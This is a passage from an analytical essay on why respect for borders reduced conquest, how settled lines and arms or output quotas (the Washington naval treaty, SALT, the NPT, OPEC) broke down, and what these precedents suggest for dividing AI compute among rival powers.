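No one has been able to determine how much each cause contributed to the decline in conquest, because too many of them grew stronger at the same time and the United States contributed to several. Still, respect for borders accounts for a different share of the decline in large conquests than in small ones.

The norm of respecting borders contributed least to the near-disappearance of attempts to annex whole countries. Before 1945, recognised borders often failed to save a state from a stronger neighbour. The main changes after 1945 were that a large war became more dangerous and the states opposed to one became stronger. The norm probably had more influence on what invaders did after winning, when they replaced a government but left the country's borders alone.

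The case for crediting accepted borders is stronger in the many places where nobody attacked. Schultz notes that recent conquests more often involve areas where sovereignty was contested or undetermined. Russia's attack on Ukraine stands out partly because Russia took large areas that other countries recognise as Ukrainian. This evidence is somewhat circular, since an area is contested because somebody wants it. But settled borders have stayed peaceful in Latin America and in much of Africa and Europe, under different protectors, economies and forms of government. No rival explanation fits all of those regions equally well.

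On this evidence, respect for existing borders was a secondary cause of the decline in conquest, and probably an important reason why most neighbours stopped quarrelling over territory. It worked best where a large war was already unattractive for other reasons. AI powers that already feared a fight could expect a settled division of compute to give them fewer occasions for one, but the history of borders offers little reason to think that the division itself would make them fear a fight.

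## How settled borders are broken

A government that wants land but fears war can try to seize a piece that its neighbour will not think worth a war. Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counts 112 of these seizures, known as faits accomplis, from 1918 to 2016, but only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat led another state to hand over land.

The attacker first chooses a place that is worth less to the defender than the damage a war would do. Suppose a border district is worth 2 to the defender, and a war over it would do the defender 5 of damage. The defender would be worse off fighting, even if it were certain to get the district back. The attacker moves in quickly, before the defender can send reinforcements or find allies, and then stops. The defender must then decide whether to start a war.

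A threat leaves the decision to start a war with the attacker, who must either fight or back down in public if the defender refuses. It also gives the defender time to prepare, and a government that gives up a district under threat invites further demands. In 2014, Russia could have threatened to attack Ukraine unless it gave up Crimea, but as Altman points out, it occupied the peninsula and gambled that no war would follow.

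These figures count only gains, so they do not show which method succeeds more often. They also leave out private threats by governments. According to the Dickey Center, Altman's later book shows that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945.

One reason for miscalculation is that the attacker may be unable to convince anyone it has stopped. If it took five such districts one after another, the defender would lose 10, twice the damage of a war, even though no single district was worth fighting for. A defender who expects this has good reason to fight for the first district. An attacker therefore does better to stop somewhere that looks final, such as a coast or a river, for the same reason Schelling's retreating army did.

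### Kuwait and Crimea

On 2 August 1990, Iraq's army overran the whole of Kuwait, whose independence and borders Iraq had accepted in 1963. Iraq was deep in debt after its war with Iran and accused Kuwait of taking oil from a field that lay under both countries. No treaty obliged an outside power to defend Kuwait. A week before the invasion, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that the United States took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait. She said afterwards that nobody had expected him to take the entire country.

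Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in August 1990 was too big to overlook. It erased a UN member state, gave Iraq control of about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves and put its army on the Saudi border. The Security Council demanded a withdrawal the same day, declared the annexation void a week later and authorised force in November. The United States sent more than 500,000 troops, and the coalition it led had driven the Iraqis out by the end of February 1991. A UN commission later marked the old border on the ground, and Iraq recognised the result in 1994.

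Having a clear border helped the coalition agree on what to restore, but it had not prevented the invasion. Saddam Hussein knew where the border was, but in July 1990 he could not see the coalition that would restore it, because it had not yet formed. Had he taken only the disputed oilfield and the two islands near Iraq's short coastline, he might have kept them, because fewer governments would have sent armies to get them back. This is a guess, but every fait accompli depends on guessing that others will not fight to reverse it.

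Russia's seizure of Crimea fit Altman's pattern more closely. In late February 2014, a few days after Ukraine's president fled Kyiv, soldiers without insignia took over the regional parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia already had troops on the peninsula because it leased a naval base at Sevastopol. It staged a referendum on 16 March and annexed Crimea two days later. Ukraine's new government, less than a month old, withdrew its forces before the end of March.

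Crimea was a sizeable territory with about two million people and thousands of Ukrainian soldiers when Russia seized it in 2014. Russia, the United States and Britain had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, but that promise did not oblige anyone to fight for them, and nobody did. The UN General Assembly declared Crimea's referendum on joining Russia invalid by 100 votes to 11. Western governments imposed travel bans and froze the assets of selected Russians, but held back heavier sanctions on banks and oil technology until July.

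Russia didn't stop at Crimea, although the peninsula looked like a natural place to stop because only a narrow neck of land joins it to the mainland. In April 2014 armed groups with Russian backing seized government buildings in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east, which consists of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country.

The weak response to Crimea gave Russian leaders little reason to expect a severe penalty for taking more land, but a single case cannot prove that it caused the larger invasion. Ukraine was also rebuilding its army and moving closer to the West during the eight years in between, which may have persuaded Russian leaders that waiting would leave them worse off.

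### Two lines in Nagorno-Karabakh

Before these seizures, Kuwait and Ukraine each controlled the border that other governments recognised. In Nagorno-Karabakh, the recognised border and the line of actual control were in different places for almost thirty years.

Nagorno-Karabakh was a mostly Armenian district inside Soviet Azerbaijan. Because it was not itself a republic, it legally belonged to Azerbaijan when the Soviet Union broke up. Armenian forces won the war that followed, and by the 1994 ceasefire they held most of the district and all or part of seven surrounding districts, from which hundreds of thousands of Azerbaijanis had fled. No government, including Armenia's, recognised the breakaway republic there.

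Azerbaijan had legal title to land that the Armenians controlled, so both could claim to be the holder. The holder's rule cannot prevent a fight when each side thinks the rule favours it.

Unlike many new borders, the front line did not become more settled with time. Trenches and minefields ran along it, so nobody traded across it, and the Azerbaijanis who had fled still wanted to go home. Meanwhile, Azerbaijan spent its oil income on a stronger army. In 2020 it recovered the surrounding districts and part of Nagorno-Karabakh in a 44-day war. In September 2023 it took the rest in about a day, and more than 100,000 Armenians, almost the entire population, fled.

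Few governments treated either offensive as a conquest, because most had always regarded the land as Azerbaijan's. In August 2025 Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled the text of a peace treaty that accepts the old boundaries between Soviet republics as their international border. They settled on this administrative line only after Azerbaijan had retaken all the land on its side by force.

### The Donbas boundary

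In Ukraine, an administrative line has made peace harder to reach. Since 2022 Ukraine has faced a much larger power that denies the border is legitimate at all. Discussing Ukrainian territorial concessions in October 2026, President Vladimir Putin said, "This is not their territory, it is the territory of historical Russia," as quoted in Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). Someone who holds this view has no reason to think Ukraine would be giving anything up.

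Although "historical Russia" has no agreed boundaries, Russia's formal demands still follow those that Soviet officials drew for local administration. Moscow wants other countries to recognise its control of Crimea and all of Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson. It declared those four regions annexed in September 2022, but its army does not hold all of their territory. In the Donbas, the demands include about 5,200 square kilometres that Russia has failed to capture in almost five years of fighting, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса* (2026).

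That is less than 1% of Ukraine's territory. The Donetsk region extends west of the current front line, so if Russia stopped there, it would be clear that it had not taken the whole region. If the region ended at the front, Russia could stop and announce that it had taken all of it. Ukraine would prefer to stop at the front. A source close to President Volodymyr Zelensky's office told Meduza that Kyiv would accept a ceasefire there "as soon as today", but would not give up its territories.

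American negotiators proposed redrawing the Donetsk and Luhansk regions so that Russia could claim full control of both while Ukraine kept the land it held, according to sources of The Economist cited in Meduza's *US proposed Ukraine redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026). Ukrainian-held towns would have become part of neighbouring Ukrainian regions. In 24 Канал's *США пропонують змінити межі Донеччини заради кінця війни* (2026), the military commentator Pavlo Narozhnyi said this would require changing the constitution, which he called practically impossible under martial law.

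Ukraine rejected the U.S. proposal to redraw the borders of Donetsk and Luhansk. A Ukrainian source close to the talks told The Telegraph that Ukraine would never recognise Russia's hold on occupied land, "neither de facto nor de jure" (quoted in Meduza, *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders*, 2026). The proposal also dealt with only two of the four regions Russia claims, so Russia could have kept demanding the rest of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson. And once negotiators had moved one boundary to satisfy a claim, neither side would have had much reason to regard the next as final.

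Zelensky said that at talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, Russia claimed to hold Donbas land that Ukraine controls, and that the Americans confirmed Ukraine's version (Vivdych 2026, *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas land Ukraine controls*). The Americans also asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas in return for NATO membership. Zelensky said the discussion had produced no concrete proposal, and he ruled out recognising occupied land as Russian (Percival 2026, *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off*). He would not order a retreat, but he would put the question to a referendum if Ukraine received a full security package, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US asked if Ukraine would leave Donbas for NATO*.

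The meeting produced a large prisoner exchange but no progress on territory, a ceasefire or long-term guarantees. On 7 December the Kremlin said it had no plans for another three-way round before the end of the year, but that it was too early to call the process stalled (Xinhua, *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end*, 2026). By then, European governments were preparing their own format for talks, with a working group on territorial disputes and a "snapback" mechanism for sanctions (Nowakowsky, *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*, 2026).

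It is hard to say how much the regional boundary itself has prolonged the war. If Russia's demands only reflected its strength, they should have shrunk in the autumn of 2026. On 1 November, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Russian forces had lost the initiative across the front as a whole (NV, *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses*, 2026). In the last week of November, Russia suffered its sixth consecutive net loss of territory, by Jomini of the West's count (*The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, 2026). Yet at Abu Dhabi Russia still demanded the rest of the Donetsk region (Zoria, *Day one in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

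Schelling's theory would predict a demand that stays at a regional boundary while the front moves the other way. But Putin may simply believe that he will do better later, for instance if Western support for Ukraine weakens. According to The Economist's sources, American officials also feared that Moscow would use talks about European security as a pretext to keep fighting. If they were right, a new map of the Donbas would not have ended the war. Because the old boundary makes any compromise easier to recognise as a retreat, it is a serious obstacle for a leader who wants to stop fighting, though a leader who wants to continue can also use it as an excuse.

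The 5,200 square kilometres are like the bush in Myerson's fence, because each government has reason to fear what the other would conclude from a concession. Ukraine also has a more practical reason to refuse. It has fortified much of this land and would be easier to attack without it.

### Why fewer wars end in treaties

Ukraine's refusal to recognise its losses is typical of wars since 1945. *The Vanishing Peace*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, San Diego, reports that fewer than a third of interstate wars since the Second World War have ended in peace treaties. Many stopped with a ceasefire that left the armies in place and the dispute unresolved. Before 1945, a defeated country usually signed a treaty soon after the fighting and gave up its claims.

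The dissertation attributes this to the territorial integrity norm, which has made a government's agreement to give up land close to permanent. In the nineteenth century, a government that signed away a province could hope to take it back in the next war. Today, it would be breaking the norm if it tried. The norm also weakens the winner's position, because annexing conquered land without the loser's consent now has far worse consequences for the winner.

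Suppose a defeated government values a lost province at 10 and sees a 20% chance of recovering it some day. If signing a treaty would lower that chance only to 15%, the government would give up 0.5 in expected value by signing. If signing would lower the chance to zero, it would give up 2. A winner who offers aid and trade worth 1 can get a signature in the first case but not in the second, where the government gives up more because everyone would expect the treaty to hold.

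The dissertation tests this on interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. Since 1919, neighbours whose boundaries were settled before a war have been far more likely to sign a peace agreement than neighbours with contested ones, and have signed sooner. Before 1919, settled boundaries made an agreement less likely. Treaties also used to give land to the winner, but now they generally restore the earlier border or send the dispute to arbitration.

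There have been few interstate wars, and neighbours who settle their borders probably get on better in other ways, so the norm may not explain all of the difference. But Azerbaijan shows why a loser might refuse to sign. If it had signed the land away in 1994, it would have been the aggressor in 2020. Instead it kept its legal claim through 26 years of ceasefire, and other governments were less inclined to object when it was strong enough to act on that claim.

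But according to the same dissertation, as the norm grew stronger, neighbours with settled borders became far less likely to go to war than similar neighbours with contested ones. So the norm seems to prevent some wars while making others harder to end. Similarly, a government could be reluctant to sign a treaty that fixed its share of the world's compute permanently, because it expected the treaty to last.

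### Four conditions of failure

The cases suggest that a settled line is in danger under any of four conditions:

1. A rival can break it in steps too small for the defender to answer one at a time.
2. The parties disagree about which line counts, or about who held what when the settlement began.
3. A strong power expects to gain more by changing the line than by keeping it.
4. Nobody strong enough to defend the line is willing to do so, or makes that willingness clear in time.

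These conditions often occur together and make one another worse. If nobody will defend a line, a power can safely commit larger breaches, and after getting away with several it may expect to gain more from the next. A disputed baseline also gives potential defenders an excuse to stay out, since they can say they do not know who broke the rule.

In slides for the research firm NSI (2018), Altman argued that a threat may credibly deter an all-out invasion but not a small seizure of territory, or fait accompli, and that announcing a clear policy does not fully solve the problem. He thought a miscalculated seizure by Russia or China was probably the most likely way for a war to start between the United States and either country.

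His preferred remedy in many cases was a tripwire, a small force that cannot hold the ground but whose loss would draw its government into the fight. The Western garrisons in West Berlin were a tripwire during the Cold War. They could not have defeated the Soviet troops around them, but the Soviet Union could not have taken the city without killing American, British and French soldiers. A tripwire removes the low-risk way to take territory, because even a small seizure would mean attacking a major power.

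Altman also listed the drawbacks of tripwire troops. Sending them can provoke a crisis, an ally's soldiers may not deter the attacker, and American soldiers may not be worth the risk. A tripwire also works only on an attacker who wants to avoid a war, and Russia in 2022 was prepared to start one.

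## Fixed shares of warships, missiles and output

Unlike the land that borders divide, warships, missiles and oil output can be increased, so an agreement to freeze governments' shares of them has to control what governments produce next as well as what they already hold. An agreement on chips would have to do the same. Its closest precedents are the naval treaty of 1922, the missile freeze of 1972, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the oil quotas of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries.

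### Stopping where the navies stood

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers). On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that nobody build any more capital ships for ten years and naming the ones each navy should scrap. The United States would give up 30, including 15 new ones on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

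Hughes did not try to work out what each navy needed, because he thought each nation could find grounds for building. One nation is "as free to compete as another", he said in his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). He told his ambassador in Tokyo that the only alternatives were "competition in production or stopping where we are" (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). American admirals had wanted a plan based on needs. Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) recounts that they asked for a ratio of 10:10:5 with Britain and Japan, to be reached by finishing the ships already under way. President Warren Harding and Hughes overruled them.

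| | Ships kept under Hughes's plan | Tons kept under Hughes's plan | Final treaty limit in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 501,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 22 | 604,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 300,000 | 315,000 |

The fleets that Hughes wanted to keep were in a ratio of about 6:5:3, with Britain ahead. The final limits, which governed the replacement of old ships, were in a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each, according to the treaty text published by San Diego State University. Britain gave up a lead in tonnage, though its ships were older than the American ones and it could not afford an arms race. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, admitted that nobody had calculated the ratio exactly. He called it "a practical principle of easy application", Hall reports.

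The powers agreed to stop at existing strength, but they measured it differently. The Americans counted a half-finished ship as half a ship, according to a contemporary press report kept by the National Library of New Zealand. This helped the United States, which had 15 new ships in its programme. By the American count, Japan had closer to 50% than 60% of American strength, so Hughes could present 60% as generous. The Japanese delegation put Britain's existing strength at 147 and Japan's at 70.5, against 100 for the United States, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

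They also argued over a single battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes listed it as launched but unfinished, so due for scrapping, while Japanese newspapers insisted that it was already in service. Japan kept it. To restore the balance, the United States completed two more battleships, Britain built two new ones, and all three navies scrapped older ships to make room.

### Why Japan accepted 60%

Japanese naval planners believed they needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners made much the same calculation, so they wanted to hold Japan to 60%. A Japanese policy paper of November 1921 described 70% as absolutely necessary, but also described the success of the Washington conference as absolutely imperative, because failure would start a worse race. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, thought Japan could not win that race and overruled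 his officers.

In return, Kato got an agreement that the three powers would not strengthen their bases on many of the Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. This left Singapore and Pearl Harbor, both about 3,000 miles or more from Japan, as the nearest places where Britain and the United States could develop a major base. If distance and duties elsewhere kept 40% of the American fleet out of a battle near Japan, the remaining 315,000 tons would only equal the Japanese fleet. The agreement illustrates Fearon's point that states can link one issue to another, since a limit on bases made up for Japan's lower limit on ships.

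American codebreakers were also reading Japanese cables, which confirmed what Japan would need to accept 60%, according to a history of the treaties published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Hughes's ratio was an obvious number, and the cables gave him good reason to believe it was within the bargaining range.

### The race moves to cruisers

Hughes had also proposed tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain refused to limit its cruisers in proportion to other navies, because it thought the number it needed depended on the length of its trade routes. France objected on similar grounds. The treaty therefore let each navy build as many smaller warships as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches.

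Designers immediately planned ships right up to those limits. By April 1925 the five powers had laid down 41 cruisers since the end of the war, 19 of them in Japan, according to Hansard (1925), the record of the British Parliament. Some of these were laid down before the treaty. By November 1928 the British Empire had completed seven cruisers of the 10,000-ton type and was building six more, while the United States was building eight, according to Hansard (1928).

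The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argued that the new ships were not very useful, because they were too weakly protected to fight a battleship and little better than smaller cruisers at hunting merchant ships. Each navy wanted them because its rivals had them and because they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class". Without the upper limit to aim for, designers might have produced a wider range of ships.

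Cruisers were already growing before 1922, so the treaty was not the only cause of this competition. The cruiser race also cost far less than the battleship race it partly replaced, and naval budgets fell. But the powers spent eight years trying to close the gap in the treaty. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on the number or size of cruisers to allow. The London treaty of 1930 set cruiser limits for Britain, the United States and Japan, but not for France and Italy.

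Outsiders could see whether a navy had a battleship, but they could not easily tell how much it weighed. Japan declared its *Nachi*- and *Atago*-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but Hall notes that they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. The treaty had no inspectors to check.

### Why Japan gave notice

In London, Japan got almost 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers, the type its admirals cared about most. The compromise caused a political crisis in Tokyo. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi won approval for the treaty, but a gunman shot him six weeks later and he eventually died of his wounds. The admirals who opposed the treaties were led by Kato Kanji, who had declared in Washington that "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted the lower ratio. They then drove the London treaty's supporters out of the navy's senior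 posts.

By 1934 Japan wanted a "common upper limit" for all navies, which meant equality with Britain and the United States. Saito named "the discontinuance of the ratio system" as part of Japan's basic policy in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, a note delivered with Japan's formal notice that it would leave the treaty. Hull (1934) replied for the United States the same day in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, accepting equality of security but not equality of armaments. A Japanese fleet as large as the American one would have dominated the western Pacific, because the United States also had to guard the Atlantic. The treaty expired at the end of 1936.

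Under the old ratio, Japan was arguably the strongest naval power in its own waters. Hall calls the ratio a disastrous mistake because it offended Japan without giving Britain and the United States the superiority they wanted. A government can apparently resent an unequal number even when the arrangement serves it well.

Japan had other reasons for leaving besides resentment. It had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and withdrawn from the League of Nations, and its leaders now had more use for a large navy. Governments had also expected in the 1920s that saving money on warships would help their economies, but by the mid-1930s they had found that building warships created jobs. The division failed once Japan wanted more than its share and feared the alternative less than it had in 1921.

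### Two obvious lines for missiles

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines) for five years. This Interim Agreement was part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks known as SALT I. The freeze included launchers under construction, which favoured the Soviet Union because it was building quickly while the United States had stopped adding to its total.

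| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | about 1,600 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,350 |

Each side could add some submarine launchers if it retired older missiles. President Richard Nixon could defend the lower American total because the agreement did not count bombers or warheads, and the United States had more of both. The freeze also stopped Soviet construction without requiring the Americans to give up anything they were building.

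Many senators saw only that the Soviet Union was allowed more. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. Existing holdings had been the obvious place to set limits in 1972, but equal limits were easier to defend to voters. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side. SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979, kept equal ceilings and would have required the Soviet Union to dismantle about 250 launchers and bombers.

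Japan had also asked for equality with a rival that was allowed more, and had been refused. Relative power explains much of the difference. The United States was at least as strong as the Soviet Union and could threaten to outbuild it, so an equal ceiling was close to the real balance. Japan was a much weaker industrial power than the United States, and equal fleets would have given Japan more than the United States thought Japan could get by competing.

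As with the cruisers, the two sides competed in what the negotiators had left unlimited. Both put several warheads on each missile and aimed them at separate targets, so warheads increased by thousands while the number of launchers hardly changed. The Soviet Union was also able to replace some of its missiles with much larger ones, because the two sides had never agreed on a definition of a heavy missile.

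Satellites made the launchers fairly easy to count, since a silo takes many months to dig and cannot be moved. In the SALT I talks, negotiators used American figures for Soviet forces because Soviet officials would not supply their own. By SALT II, both sides were willing to sign an agreed table of their holdings.

### After New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could check how many warheads were on a particular missile. By convention, each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more.

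Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, so it expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. When the treaty expired, President Trump called it badly negotiated and asked for a new one. A few days later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would not exceed the old limits as long as the United States did not.

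That left the old numbers as a possible tacit settlement. There is some precedent for this. The SALT I freeze expired in October 1977, but the United States and the Soviet Union said they would keep observing it while they negotiated. The United States never ratified SALT II, yet both countries broadly kept to its ceilings until the Americans deliberately exceeded them in late 1986.

The New START limits are harder to maintain in this way. Satellite images show how many silos a country has, but not how many warheads are on each missile. Both countries have spare warheads they could load onto existing missiles, and either might suspect the other of loading them long before it had proof.

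China's growing arsenal also makes equality a less obvious choice. It is still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals, and China has refused to join the two countries in accepting limits. Some American strategists want enough weapons to deter Russia and China together. If the United States insisted on matching their combined total, and Russia insisted on matching the United States, both demands could be met only if China had no weapons.

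### A date that divides the nuclear powers from everyone else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, fixed which countries may have nuclear weapons but not how many. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country that joined had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check its civilian nuclear material.

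No principle of justice favours the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967. China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested a bomb in October 1964, whereas India, which tested its first device in May 1974, could join only as a country without nuclear weapons. But the date was less arbitrary than it looks. No other country carried out its first test between those two explosions, so any cutoff in that period of almost ten years would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states. No country's first test was close enough to the chosen date for it to argue about a few weeks.

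They also chose an event that others could detect. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and releases radioactive material, but a finished bomb can be hidden. Israel probably had a usable weapon by the middle of 1967 but has never acknowledged one. A rule based on the ability to build a bomb would have started arguments about several countries. Because the cut-off came 18 months before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, no government could rush to test a bomb to qualify. The missile freeze's ban on starting new silos, by contrast, began on 1 July 1972, five weeks after the two leaders signed. Five weeks is too short to matter much for silos, but a company could take delivery of many thousands of chips in that time.

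In return, the countries without nuclear weapons received two main promises. They would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. The second promise had no deadline. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the weapons they had at the height of the Cold War, but none of the five has given up its arsenal.

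India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. India has long objected that the treaty legalised the arsenals of a few countries and forbade everyone else's. North Korea joined in 1985, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. But South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. In 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

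Countries had reasons to accept this inequality that Japan lacked in 1934. Many cared less about matching the United States than about keeping the bomb from their neighbours, whom the treaty also restrained. Others, such as West Germany, relied on American protection. Some of the restraint credited to the treaty might therefore have happened without it, because of alliances or the expense of a weapons programme. A government that wanted a bomb badly enough could also stay outside the treaty, as India did, so the members look more restrained than countries in general.

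### How to get a bigger share by measuring more

OPEC's members began setting national production quotas in 1982 to stop the price of oil from falling. Each wanted the others to pump less while it pumped more. They have never had a permanent formula for dividing the total, but in the 1980s they discussed basing each country's share on its oil reserves and other factors.

Reported reserves then jumped. Kuwait raised its figure from about 67 billion barrels to 93 billion in 1984. Over the next few years, the United Arab Emirates roughly tripled its figure, Venezuela about doubled its figure, and Iran and Iraq made large increases. Saudi Arabia raised its figure from about 170 billion barrels to 255 billion. Together, the six countries added more than 250 billion barrels without announcing discoveries close to that size.

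Dividing production according to reported reserves tempts each country to exaggerate. Suppose two countries each report 100 billion barrels, so each gets half of production. If one of them reports 200 billion instead, its share rises to two thirds. If the other then does the same, both are back to half, but if it had kept reporting honestly, it would have lost a third of its production.

Whether this happened is disputed. The increases came close together, and several countries then reported nearly the same reserves year after year while pumping billions of barrels, which suggests that politics influenced the figures. But the Western companies that ran many of the fields until the 1970s may have reported too little, and engineers had learned to recover more oil from the same rock, so some of the increase was probably justified. Reserves never became the agreed basis for quotas, so the countries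 were at most preparing for a formula that was never adopted. Outsiders cannot settle the question without data on individual fields, which most of these governments keep secret.

Padding is easier to see when quotas are based on recent production. In late 2016 OPEC and several other producers negotiated cuts, each measured from a baseline level of the country's output. Russia agreed to cut from its October output, its highest since the Soviet period. In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates held up an agreement until its partners raised its baseline from about 3.2 million barrels a day to 3.5 million. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait also got higher baselines in that deal. At the end of 2023 Angola left OPEC after rejecting a lower quota.

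The producers have since tried to stop members from influencing their own baselines. In November 2025 they approved a mechanism to set the 2027 baselines by assessing how much oil each country could pump over a sustained period. Assessing capacity makes it less profitable to pump extra oil just before a deal, but it rewards countries for drilling wells they do not need.

### The four compared

| | Duration | Division | Checks | What ended or weakened it |
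|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty | 1922 to 1936 | Unequal, 5:5:3 | Capital ships were visible, but nobody verified tonnage | Japan's demand for equality and wish to expand |
| SALT I freeze | 1972 to 1977, then observed informally | More launchers for the Soviet Union | Satellites | American demand for equality, and more warheads per missile |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force since 1970 | Five countries may have the bomb | Inspectors in countries without it | Countries outside, North Korea's exit and slow disarmament |
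| OPEC quotas | Since 1982, with frequent revisions | Bargained country by country | Outside estimates of output, but little access to reserves | Overproduction, disputed baselines and departures |

The most unequal of the four divisions has lasted longest. Four cases are too few to show that inequality is harmless, but they suggest that it matters who gets the smaller share. Most countries without nuclear weapons were not competing with the United States, and many had its protection. Japan's navy, by contrast, was preparing to fight the navy that had the larger share. A small country with few chips might accept a modest limit on them if its neighbours did the same, but a close rival of the leading AI power would be in Japan's position and more likely to demand equality as it caught up.

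Being easy to verify did not guarantee that an agreement would last. American satellites could count Soviet silos more reliably than anyone could weigh a Japanese cruiser, yet within months the Senate objected to the missile freeze because it disliked the numbers, though it did not doubt the count. Poor measurement gave OPEC's members a reason to reopen the division each time they met, and quotas have survived largely because the members were willing to revise them. The naval treaty let a power whose security needs had changed call a conference to reconsider the terms, but any change needed the others' consent, and Britain and the United States would not give Japan equality.

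## What happens when power shifts after a settlement

Britain and the United States could let Japan leave the naval treaty without a war because they could still build more warships than Japan. By contrast, a power that expects to fall behind its rival may be tempted into a preventive attack.

Fearon traces this danger to a commitment problem, a state's inability to promise credibly that it will honour today's deal once it has become stronger. The rising power would make the promise, since it would rather grow in peace, but nobody could enforce it. The problem remains even if the two sides agree on who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly. It can arise even if the declining power expects no attack and fears only the terms it would have to accept in a later peace.

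German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia, whose army was growing. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its policy threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, without attacking Austria-Hungary or Germany. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. The fear of Russian growth made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, though Fearon doubts that it caused the war by itself, because Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

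### A two-period example

Suppose two powers divide one unit of compute in each of two periods, with 0.4 going to the declining power and 0.6 to the rising power. A war in the first period gives the winner everything in both periods and reduces each side's payoff by *c*. The declining power's chance of winning a war is 0.4 in the first period and 0.2 in the second.

If the declining power attacks now, it can expect 0.4 × 2 − *c*, or 0.8 − *c*. If it keeps the peace and its share later falls to match its strength, it gets 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6.

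| Cost of war to each side | Declining power attacks now | Peace, with its share later cut to 0.2 | Peace, with its share kept at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

If a power expects its share of 0.4 to be cut, it gains by attacking when the loss from war is 0.15, but not when the loss is 0.25. If its share were truly protected, it would have no reason to attack in either case.

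A status quo settlement is supposed to provide that protection, so the peace depends on what the rising power will do in the second period. It will then hold 0.6 and have a 0.8 chance of winning a war over the one remaining unit. If war costs 0.15, it can expect 0.65 from fighting, which is more than it holds, so it will break the line. If war costs 0.25, it can expect 0.55, which is less than it holds, so it will keep to the line.

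The rising power therefore breaks the settlement whenever the shift in the odds, 0.2, is greater than the cost of war. In the same cases, the declining power would attack to avoid a cut to its share. If war costs 0.25, the settlement holds, but the declining power would not have attacked even without it. If war costs 0.15, the declining power would need the settlement's protection but has no reason to expect the rising power to keep to the settlement.

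A settlement could still prevent war in a close case if breaking it brought an extra penalty. If other governments imposed sanctions worth 0.06, the rising power would expect 0.59 from a war with losses of 0.15, and would keep to the settlement.

### How fast is too fast?

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) extends the argument to a future with no fixed end. To prevent an attack, the rising power can offer the declining power everything there is to divide in the current period. It can also promise future concessions, but only up to the point where it would rather fight than make them. War follows if the current offer and the promises together are worth less to the declining power than what it could expect from fighting now.

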